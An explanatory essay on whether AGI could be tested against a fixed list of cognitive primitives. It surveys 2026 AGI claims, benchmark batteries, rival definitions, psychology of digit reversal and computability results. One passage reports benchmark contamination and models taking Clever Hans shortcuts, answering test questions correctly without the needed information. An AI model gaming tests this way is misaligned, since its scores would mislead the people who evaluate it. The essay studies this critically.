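# Finite cognitive primitives as a test for artificial general intelligence

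## The claim, and the tests it would replace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with at least the breadth and level of cognitive ability of a human adult. Researchers have proposed tests for machine intelligence of this kind since Alan Turing's 1950 paper, and most current tests give a system many tasks and count how many it completes. Some researchers think a shorter and more conclusive test is possible. They think general intelligence consists of a limited number of cognitive primitives, which are basic operations or abilities that a theory does not break down further and uses to build other abilities. If they are right, anyone who claims to have built AGI could check the system against a fixed list.

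### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

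On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own journal and conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the evidence. It begins by noting that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web differs slightly, taking Brockman to have used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase does not help much. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, which humans it refers to, what they are supposed to be worse at, and what tools and memory the machine may use.

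The missing definition matters because the available ones disagree. The term has two separate origins, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in an article on military automation and technological risk. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested it as the title of a book by researchers who wanted to return to the field's early ambition of building the whole of human intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter gave intelligence a mathematical definition. They scored an agent π as

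Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because the test includes infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in general.

Later definitions compare AI with people, but in different ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Huang has given at least two definitions.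 In 2023 he described AGI as software that passes tests approximating normal human intelligence, and in March 2026 as an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found that the company benchmark was missing from Huang's September post.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. In the journalist George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that a system's level of intelligence is separate from its generality. He argues that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, and so he dates AGI to several years ago. In the same article, the AGI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Huxiu counted six representative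 evaluations of Astra with six different conclusions, and took the disagreement as a sign that AGI had not arrived. That inference is weak, because people who mean different things by a word can keep disagreeing about any system.

Since neither executive had chosen a test, the AGI Society gathered tests that researchers had proposed and looked up what anyone had measured for Astra on each. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation; the Lovelace Test, in which a program must produce something its designers cannot account for; Nilsson's Employment Test, which counts the share of human jobs a machine can do; and benchmarks for robots and driverless cars. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, as the Spanish-language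 site Diario TI reported in *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The Society did not conclude that the claim was false, since Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested.

The Society also refused to credit Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. A company can therefore have many impressive abilities spread across several systems without having one system that combines them.

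### How task batteries work

Most of the evidence about Astra came from task batteries, which are collections of tasks used together as one test. The makers write or gather the tasks and set a rule for marking each, such as an answer key or a program that checks the result. They then run the model inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during the test. The score is usually the share of tasks completed. Some makers also give the tasks to people for comparison. A battery is open-ended if its makers add new tasks as models solve the old ones.

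These were Astra's scores at its release in September 2026, as the AGI Society and Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, gave them:

| Battery | What the tasks require | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building working attacks on software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
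| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answering expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow of many steps | 41.4% |

Test batteries have advantages over the older one-off tests. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, compared the two approaches on twelve criteria borrowed from Legg and Hutter and preferred batteries on every one. A one-off test, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, needs human judges and gives only a pass or a fail. Passing it is also little evidence that a system can adapt to other tasks. A battery yields a numerical score, so testers can rank two systems and notice small improvements.

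McPherson's case depends on conditions that are now hard to meet. A battery can only measure systems that solve some of its tasks and fail others. Astra now solves all of ExploitBench and nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Testers call this saturation, and they usually respond by writing a harder battery. ARC Prize's stated policy is that its benchmarks must advance as AI capabilities do. The scores can then still be used to compare models, but a perfect score always leads to another test and never settles whether a system is generally intelligent.

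McPherson also assumed that neither the system nor its makers would know the tasks in advance. Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include the questions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. They cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that models kept answering medical test questions correctly when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the test changed slightly. Answering correctly without the necessary information suggests a shortcut. The classic example, which IEEE Spectrum recalled in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. Testers can prevent outright copying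 by keeping the tasks secret, but developers can still train systems on thousands of invented tasks of the same type.

Even perfectly secret tests would have the defect that matters most for an AGI claim. A battery contains whatever tasks its makers thought of, and nothing in it determines how many tasks or what score would be enough. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the word "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Companies can also choose which batteries to report. OpenAI's own battery, GDPval, has economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations and comes closer to its charter's definition of AGI than the others it uses. The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* that the company left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. Even a single measurement changes greatly with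 the standard of success. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about twelve hours if the tester accepts success half the time, but only on tasks of about seventy minutes if the tester requires success 80% of the time.

A well-known bet shows how hard it is to name a threshold for AGI. At the end of 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on ten tasks. The tasks, drawn from two of Marcus's earlier essays, include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Success at eight or more would count as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Marcus estimated in September that OpenAI's Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra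 de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

A threshold of eight tasks works for settling a bet, but it is arbitrary as a definition of AGI. A system can meet it with any of 56 combinations of tasks (45 with exactly eight tasks, ten with nine and one with all ten), and the rule treats them all alike. No theory explains why a system may fail two tasks but not three. The tasks also demand different levels of ability. A reader replied to Marcus and Brundage that some ask for more than AGI, since few people can write at Pulitzer or Oscar standard or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Analysts at the consultancy Forrester make the same complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. They classify Astra as an early form of AGI by their own criteria of learning, collaboration and tool-building, but concede that its learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. The AGI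 Society reached the opposite verdict from much the same public evidence.

### The dispute in *Nature*

Some people who think AGI has arrived accept that no single test for it exists and think none is needed. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued this in a comment in *Nature* that drew a published reply in February 2026. They define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth within them. They reject requirements that no individual human meets, which include perfection and mastery of every subject, according to Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the university. She writes that they also reject requiring resemblance to a human mind or superhuman ability.

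On their account, that leaves the sort of judgement people make about one another from accumulated evidence. They arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where they can point to a March 2025 experiment in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans ever achieve. They judged that leading language models already met the first two, and that it would be inconsistent to demand the third of a machine when nobody demands it of a person. They also answer objections by comparing models with people. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases. Models lack bodies, but nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen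 Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues answered that this changes the meaning of the term. For Legg and Hutter, and for the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, generality meant coping with new environments, not succeeding on a chosen set of tasks. Their main argument is that similar outputs do not establish similar abilities. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with photographs they had never seen, yet few would credit them with abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond that task. When people and language models rated news sources, the models often reached the same classifications by different criteria, and stayed confident where people withheld judgement because the evidence was thin.

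The reply's economic evidence includes occupational studies from 2023, which cannot be evidence against models released three years later. The pigeon example is stronger, but it mainly concerns success at one type of task, while Chen and colleagues rely on success at many. The main question is whether success at a wide enough variety of tasks makes it safe to infer a general capacity. Chen and colleagues think we already use such a standard when we judge people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that benchmark results meet it, even across many tasks. Neither side says how much variety would be enough. Experiments can test whether a few scores predict performance on new tasks.

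Less money depends directly on the term "AGI" than it once did. Tech Trenches reported that OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft would have ended its revenue-sharing payments once it reached AGI, but that since 27 April 2026 the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Claims of AGI still affect investors. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI, which is preparing to list its shares, needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

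### The argument for a fixed list

Neither side in *Nature* has a reason to stop testing, but someone who believes in cognitive primitives can offer one. The argument has four premises.

1. **Existence.** Some finite set of primitives is sufficient, in combination, for general intelligence. Such a set is called a basis.
2. **Identification.** Evidence can show which basis is the right one.
3. **Measurement.** Testers can test each primitive separately from the others.
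4. **Combination.** A system that has every primitive can also combine them as new tasks require.

It follows that a finite list of tests, one for each primitive, can decide whether a system is AGI. A full score would show that the system is AGI, instead of prompting testers to write harder questions. Leaked questions would do less damage, because the list specifies only abilities and testers could write new questions for each. Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, have since built AGI tests on a fixed list of abilities.

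In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, an older proposal that Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato described in 2012, the tester has a fixed set of ingredients, which the agent knows in advance. The agent counts as generally intelligent if and only if it can pass any test that someone could construct from them. The ingredients are finite, but the possible tests may not be, and nobody can run them all. A tester limited to a finite test has to examine the parts and infer that the system can handle the combinations, and the fourth premise, about combination, is there to justify that inference.

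Such a list could be used either to refute or to establish a claim that a system is AGI. If the ability to learn from new experience is necessary for general intelligence, a system without it is not AGI, however well it does elsewhere. Refuting the claim this way requires only that the one item be necessary and the test of it be fair. The list can be incomplete, and the combination premise is not needed. Establishing the claim requires all four premises, because passing every item has to be sufficient for general intelligence.

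ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, but denies that solving it proves AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise expect general intelligence to bring strong benchmark performance, but refuse to infer general intelligence from strong performance.

Showing that a system is not generally intelligent requires only that it fail one necessary item, but it is hard to show that any item is necessary. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Anyone who lists language as necessary must either deny that these people are generally intelligent or explain why the requirement applies only to machines. Stephen Hawking's paralysis raises the same problem for any list that requires motor skills. Even if a whole list is sufficient for general intelligence,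 some of its items may not be necessary. If two different lists are each sufficient, a system built on one can fail an item on the other and still be generally intelligent.

Measurement errors also affect the two uses differently. A Clever Hans shortcut produces a false pass, which can invalidate an attempt to establish AGI but at worst causes a refutation to be missed. An unfamiliar or badly fitted procedure produces a false failure, which can invalidate a refutation. The second kind of error could be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that draws only on a few innate concepts, Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A test that mixes several abilities is less of a problem for a refutation, provided that general intelligence requires all of them. If a memory test also requires good eyesight, failing it doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, because a blind person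 can be generally intelligent.

A fixed list would also make gaps in the evidence more serious. If nobody has run a particular open-ended battery on Astra, people can argue about whether one more missing score among many matters, but if a list is supposed to be sufficient, a single untested item leaves the claim unproved.

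## What counts as a cognitive primitive

If a cognitive primitive is whatever a theory does not break down further, the definition does not settle which primitives to test, because theorists who stop at different points will have different primitives. Palmer and Kimchi (1986), in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, described how psychologists split a complex operation into simpler ones, split those again, and choose where to stop. Some stop when they reach a set of simple operations picked in advance. Others stop when an operation matches a known physical component, such as a neuron. Many stop well above either point and leave further breakdown to colleagues. Palmer and Kimchi warned that different sets of primitives can produce quite different analyses of the same behaviour.

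Researchers apply the word "primitive" to at least five kinds of thing: elementary processing steps, mechanisms of a cognitive architecture, abilities on which people differ, faculties such as attention, and innate concepts such as "object". Repeating the digits 5, 8, 2 in reverse order is a small enough task to describe in terms of each kind.

### Steps and mechanisms

An elementary processing step is a single operation on information, such as comparing two items or copying one into memory. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to build a theory of thought from such steps. Their problem solver had a set of memories, a number of primitive processes that operated on the memories' contents, and exact rules for combining the processes into programs. One such program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it the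 first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and it proved 38 of them. They expected a person's program for mathematics to resemble that person's program for choosing chess moves, so a theorist could use the same kinds of process to explain very different tasks.

In this work, each "basic" process had to be unambiguous and physically possible, and together the processes had to be "sufficient" and "convenient" for the program. Newell and colleagues took no particular care to match them one by one with human mental steps. If people turned out to prove theorems in smaller steps, the Logic Theorist would be wrong in its details as a theory of human thought, but it would still prove theorems. They accepted that similar results do not imply similar processes, but they thought a mechanism that had been shown to work was strong evidence when no rival could do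 as much. That argument weakens once someone writes a program that succeeds with different steps.

More than one program could explain how a person reverses even three digits. On the traditional account, the person scans the list forwards repeatedly. To reverse 5, 8, 2, you run through all three digits and say "two", run through the first two and say "eight", then recall the first and say "five". This takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 retrievals, and for n digits it takes n(n+1)/2. Someone who can step backwards through the list needs only n. If people do scan repeatedly, the gaps between spoken digits should shrink, because each scan is shorter than the last.

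Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, looked for repeated scanning by timing 24 people as they repeated spoken lists forward and backward. Each list was as long as the person could reliably manage. Forward recall took about 0.49 seconds per digit and backward recall about 0.83, but only two people showed convincing signs of repeated scanning. Timing alone could not have settled the question, because a straight line also fits the scanning pattern well over five digits, so the researchers checked whether the timings agreed with people's own reports. Most people reported mixing several strategies, such as grouping the digits, picturing them or working back from the last one. Retrieving a digit and saying it may still be elementary steps, but no fixed sequence of steps corresponds to "reversing a list".

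A mechanism is the permanent machinery that carries out steps. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes a cognitive architecture called ACT-R, in which separate modules place information in buffers and if-then rules act on the buffers' contents. Anderson and Matessa (1997), in *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory*, used an earlier version to explain how people recall lists. In this model, a person stores each item with its position in a group, so the digits become "5, first", "8, second" and "2, third". Reversing them requires different if-then rules, which count as knowledge, but no new mechanism. A later ACT-R simulation assumed that people reverse a list by scanning forwards through it repeatedly, group by group, and Norris and colleagues report that the simulation fitted its data well. ACT-R can therefore run a strategy that most of Norris's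 participants did not use, so knowing its mechanisms does not tell us which strategy a person will choose.

A mechanism is basic if it stays the same while a person's knowledge changes. It would no longer count as basic if people turned out to acquire it through practice, or if the architecture could behave the same way without it.

### Abilities, faculties and innate concepts

Psychologists who study abilities start from differences between people. They give many people many tests and look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a list of human abilities, came out of this work. Reversing digits has long been one of these tests. Norris and colleagues call it one of the most reliable measures of general cognitive ability, and note that scores predict children's later school learning and decline with age. Testers need lists longer than 5, 8, 2, because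 the people in the spoken experiment could reverse between five and six digits on average. Nearly all of them would get three right, so a three-digit test would show little about how they differ.

An ability is basic here if no other measured ability explains why people differ on it. It stops being basic if people who do well on one test of it do badly on another. Experiments can also show that a test draws on several abilities. Guitard, Saint Aubin and colleagues (2019) told people in advance whether they would recall a list forward or backward, and had them tap while recalling it. Tapping harmed backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use visual or spatial processes to reverse a list. If so, a low score on recalling digits backward could come from poor memory for words or from poor spatial processing.

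This approach also misses any operation that everyone performs equally well, however essential, because such an operation produces no differences in scores for the statistics to detect.

A faculty is a broad kind of work that a mind does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eight as building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, inhibition and similar forms of control). It adds problem solving and social cognition as composites of these. To repeat 5, 8, 2 backwards, you need perception to hear the digits, attention to ignore other sounds, working memory to reverse the order, and generation to speak. The paper classes working memory as an executive function that coordinates memory,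 attention and sometimes reasoning, so this task uses at least four of the eight building blocks.

A faculty is basic if it does something the other faculties cannot do together. This is hard to establish for attention, for example. Burnell and colleagues divide attention into its capacity, deliberate control over it, and involuntary shifts caused by a sudden noise or movement. They note that researchers often count deliberate control as an executive function. If that classification is right, part of attention belongs to another faculty, and the involuntary part could fail separately. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the faculties overlap, which is acceptable in a practical guide to testing but a problem for the claim that these are the basic parts of intelligence.

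The remaining kind of primitive is a concept that people do not have to learn. According to the theory of core knowledge, infants start with a few such concepts, including objects, agents and geometry. These concepts describe little of the task, because the digits 5, 8 and 2 are learned symbols. At most, they could contribute the idea of separate things that remain the same things when their order changes. An innate concept is basic if it is not built from other concepts, and evidence that infants learn it from experience would show that it is not basic. A concept can be basic in one scheme and derived in another. Core knowledge theorists treat "object" as a starting point, but Burnell and colleagues place object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, under intuitive physics, which is part of the composite faculty of problem solving.

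### Why "finite" says little by itself

The published lists differ in length and in kind, so counting their items cannot settle which is right. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) uses four classes of operation: dropping irrelevant distinctions, combining sets, testing sets (for example, for membership) and Boolean logic. It claims only that these are enough for its own constructions and one small demonstration. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) proposes six computations meant to apply to every species, so that biologists can compare animals without asking whether each one has "attention" or "memory" in the human sense. Burnell and colleagues list eight faculties and two composites.

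The existence premise, that some finite basis suffices for general intelligence, is easy to satisfy if the level of description is left open. A brain has a finite number of neurons, and Palmer and Kimchi point out that a device's physical components must be sufficient to explain what it can do, because the device works through them. At the other extreme, a theorist could list "general intelligence" as the only primitive and refuse to divide it. Both lists are finite, but neither helps a tester. The premise becomes a substantive claim only when its defender specifies the kind of primitive, and it becomes useful only if testers can recognise those primitives in a system they did not design.

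Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, thinks cognition has basic parts but that we hardly know them. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), an essay on his blog The Technium, he compares intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until they learned to control electricity and split it. He expects intelligence to be a compound too, made of dozens or perhaps hundreds of cognitive elements, combined differently in each species. He asked ChatGPT to propose a table and got 49 elements, arranged by family and by stage in a cycle of thought. He suspects that many of them are not really distinct and that many others are missing, and concludes that we are "probably very far from having discovered the complete set". In *Three Modes of Cognition* (February 2026), he still had no table and proposed three broad classes in the meantime: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the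 physical world, and continuous learning.

The comparison to chemical elements sets a high standard. Chemists could isolate elements, make compounds from them, and use gaps in the periodic table to predict undiscovered ones. Kelly's table came from a chatbot's summary of existing ideas, and an empty cell in it would not predict a missing primitive. Kelly also thinks each cognitive element needs the others as part of its identity. If he is right, nobody could isolate planning the way chemists isolate oxygen. That would undermine the premise that testers can measure each primitive separately, even if the complete set were finite.

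### What a system does and how it does it

Choosing a level also means choosing between what a system does and how it does it. This distinction comes from David Marr, whose 1982 book on vision separated three levels of explanation. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes them, the computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers which representations and processes the system uses, and the implementation level covers how physical parts carry these out. For example, the laws of aerodynamics help explain bird flight at the computational level, regardless of how muscles and feathers work.

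The word "computational" is confusing because this level leaves out the steps of the computation. Palmer and Kimchi prefer to call it a mapping from inputs to outputs, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, equates the level with behaviour. For the digit task, the mapping turns (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) into (aₙ, …, a₂, a₁). Two algorithms for this mapping are repeated scanning and reading the digits off a mental picture, and either could run on neurons or silicon.

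A test for AI has to choose between these levels. Burnell and colleagues, citing Marr, choose the level of what a system accomplishes, so that their list can apply to any design. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson support this choice. They think a theory of general intelligence should describe it independently of any medium, with human and computer intelligence as two special cases, because many human peculiarities may be accidents of history. A list of human mechanisms might fail a machine that gets the same results in another way, and it might also fail people. If testers had required repeated forward scanning, the standard account of how people reverse lists, 22 of the 24 people in Norris's spoken experiment would probably have failed.

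A behavioural item can be useful even when the theory of mechanism behind it is wrong. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that many supposed signs of symbol-processing in people are weak evidence for it, since neural networks now behave in similar ways. But it holds that a symbolic description can still be useful at the computational level. "Draws valid logical conclusions" could therefore be a good item for a list of behaviours but a bad one for a list of mechanisms.

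Very different processes can pass the same behavioural test. There are only 1,000 possible lists of three digits, so a program could store the reverse of each one and answer perfectly without reversing anything. Testing longer lists makes this impractical, because a table for ten digits would need ten billion entries. Varying the task can rule out many mechanisms without anyone looking inside the system, but it does not settle what the item measures. A language model still has the digits in its input text when it answers, so the task may not strain its memory at all, and a model that can run code can reverse the list with a single command. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, but they accept that a history test measures search ability, not memory, if the system can search the internet. They suggest giving human participants the same tools, which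 makes the comparison fairer but does not separate memory from search.

Listing mechanisms instead of behaviours helps explain how the parts combine. In the theories Palmer and Kimchi describe, every operation must get its input from the operations that feed into it, so the theory specifies how the parts connect. A list of behaviours leaves out these connections. A system that can remember digits and reverse a list in front of it may still be unable to reverse the digits it remembers. Anyone who prefers a behavioural list therefore needs separate evidence for the combination premise.

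Wang and colleagues also object to how AI researchers have used Marr's levels. Researchers usually define a problem as a fixed mapping and then look for a fixed sequence of operations to compute it, whereas a person may handle the same problem differently on different days. Wang and colleagues accept that each small step may follow a fixed rule, but think the mind selects and links the steps according to the situation. This view is compatible with a finite set of steps and fits the mixture of strategies that Norris's participants reported. It also means that one correct answer is weak evidence of a stable ability, so testers should repeat each item in different circumstances.

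### Rotation, analogy and learning

Mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object from another angle, counts as a primitive in some vocabularies but not others. Burnell and colleagues give it as an example of working memory, which they consider a joint product of several faculties. A theorist who breaks cognition into elementary steps could treat it as one operation or as a series of small turns, each followed by a check. A graphics program turns a point (x, y) through an angle θ by calculating (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). The program needs no mental image, and a large angle takes no more steps than a small one. It would pass a behavioural test but fail a test that required the human process.

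Analogy looks more like a compound. Burnell and colleagues list it as a form of reasoning and define it as spotting similarities between situations and using what is known about one to draw conclusions about the other, which involves several operations. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, define a primitive as a minimal unit of computation or representation that a system can reuse in different contexts. Their examples include retrieving the nearest match, comparing and verifying, and one could try to build analogy from these. But if a system passed tests of all three and still failed at analogies, the failure alone would not tell us whether the list lacks a primitive, such as matching the roles that things play in two situations, or the system has every primitive and cannot combine them.

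Learning a new skill is harder to classify, because learning might be a primitive or might produce new ones. Momennejad and Raileanu start with a finite set of primitives, P, and a set of operators for combining them, C. The closure, L(P, C), is everything the operators can build from the primitives, and it can be infinite even when P and C are small. Momennejad and Raileanu expect that a continually learning system will discover new primitives and so expand its closure.

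Learned skills are a problem for a fixed list of primitives. Suppose a system practises a skill until it becomes a single reusable operation, m. If the system could already have built m from its existing primitives P, adding m leaves the closure unchanged: L(P ∪ {m}, C) = L(P, C). The skill is then a shortcut, which may matter a great deal to a system with limited time, but the original list was complete. If m does expand the closure, P was not enough to generate the system's later abilities, and the process that produced m belongs on the list.

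In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) proposes that the word "intelligence" should refer to the rate at which a system's problem-solving score changes. He calls the score itself skill. A program that computes a fixed function has a constant score, so its rate is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. A system that adapts throughout its life keeps improving, at a rate that Wang assumes, without measuring it, to be roughly constant. Two systems with the same score today can have very different rates, so testers would have to watch a system learn over time. They would also have to choose problems for it to learn, and because that choice biases the result, Wang does not expect any single test to settle how intelligent a system is.

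## What computability theory shows about finite sets of operations

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It has the clearest examples of a basis, because mathematicians have proved that certain finite sets of operations are sufficient for a stated range of tasks. Nobody has proved this for a list of mental abilities.

### One gate for every truth table

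A logic gate takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and gives an output that is 0 or 1. The NAND gate ("not and") outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Suppose you want to build XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Four NAND gates are enough:

P = NAND(A, B)
Q = NAND(A, P)
R = NAND(B, P)
XOR(A, B) = NAND(Q, R)

| A | B | P | Q | R | Output |
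|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates can implement any truth table, however many inputs it has. NAND(A, A) is the same as NOT A. A NAND followed by NOT is AND, and a NAND with NOT on each of its inputs is OR. For each row of a table whose output is 1, AND and NOT gates can form a circuit that outputs 1 for that row alone, and joining these circuits with OR gives the whole table. A set of gates that can implement every truth table is functionally complete, so NAND is functionally complete by itself.

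AND and OR together are not functionally complete, meaning they cannot produce every truth table. In a circuit made only of AND and OR gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. XOR's output changes this way when A is 1 and B changes from 0 to 1, so no number of AND and OR gates can build it. In 1941, the logician Emil Post identified five limitations of this kind and proved that a set of gates is functionally complete if, for each limitation, at least one gate in the set lacks it. Anyone can check a proposed list of gates against this criterion in a few minutes, but no such check exists for a list of cognitive abilities, partly because nobody has defined the tasks that general intelligence must cover as exactly as truth tables define what gates must compute.

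Many different sets of logical operations are functionally complete, including NOR ("not or") by itself, AND with NOT, and OR with NOT. An engineer who sees only a circuit's truth table cannot tell which of these sets its builder used.

### Machines that can run any program

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, as Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the computational power of language models. A circuit that adds ten-digit numbers cannot add eleven-digit ones. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine without this limit. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. For example, a rule might make the machine write a 0, move right and go to state 5 whenever it reads a 1 in state 3. Turing proved that a single machine of this kind can produce the same output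 as any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine followed by that machine's input. Such a machine is universal. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that no general model of computation proposed so far can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

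*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that Turing-completeness is not very hard to achieve and that most general-purpose programming languages have it. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) note that some universal Turing machines use fewer than two dozen rules, and that Rule 110 needs only eight. Rule 110 updates all the cells in a row of 0s and 1s at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that this is enough for universal computation if the starting row contains suitable repeating patterns.

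These results support the existence premise by analogy, since a very small set of operations can be enough to compute anything computable. They also make the identification premise look harder to establish. A Turing machine can simulate Rule 110, and Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine, so a theorist could treat either as primitive and build the other from it. Adding a new computable operation to a Turing-complete set cannot extend what the set can compute, although it may make some computations much shorter. Knowing what a universal system can compute therefore does not help identify its primitives. Psychologists who want to know which logical operations people use need other evidence, such as which concepts people find harder to learn.

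### From machines to minds

Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, apply the theory to human thought in order to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that people cannot learn a truly new basic concept by forming and testing hypotheses, because they would already need the concept to state the hypothesis. He thought that most concepts with words of their own are basic, and so concluded that almost all of them, even "carburetor", are innate. Rule and Piantadosi think Fodor was wrong to assume that a mind could gain expressive power by acquiring a concept. Their argument has three premises:

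1. The mind is a computation, so concepts are computations too.
2. If the Church-Turing thesis is correct, a Turing-complete system can express every possible computation.
3. Human minds are Turing-complete.

It follows that a human mind has the theoretical power to express every concept, so acquiring a concept cannot mean gaining that power.

Rule and Piantadosi give two main reasons for believing that human minds are Turing-complete. First, Turing designed his machine as a model of a person, since a "computer" in 1936 was someone who calculated with pencil and paper. Second, people learn Turing-complete systems, including programming languages, and can reason about how they behave. Rule and Piantadosi think this would be provably impossible for a mind that was not itself Turing-complete.

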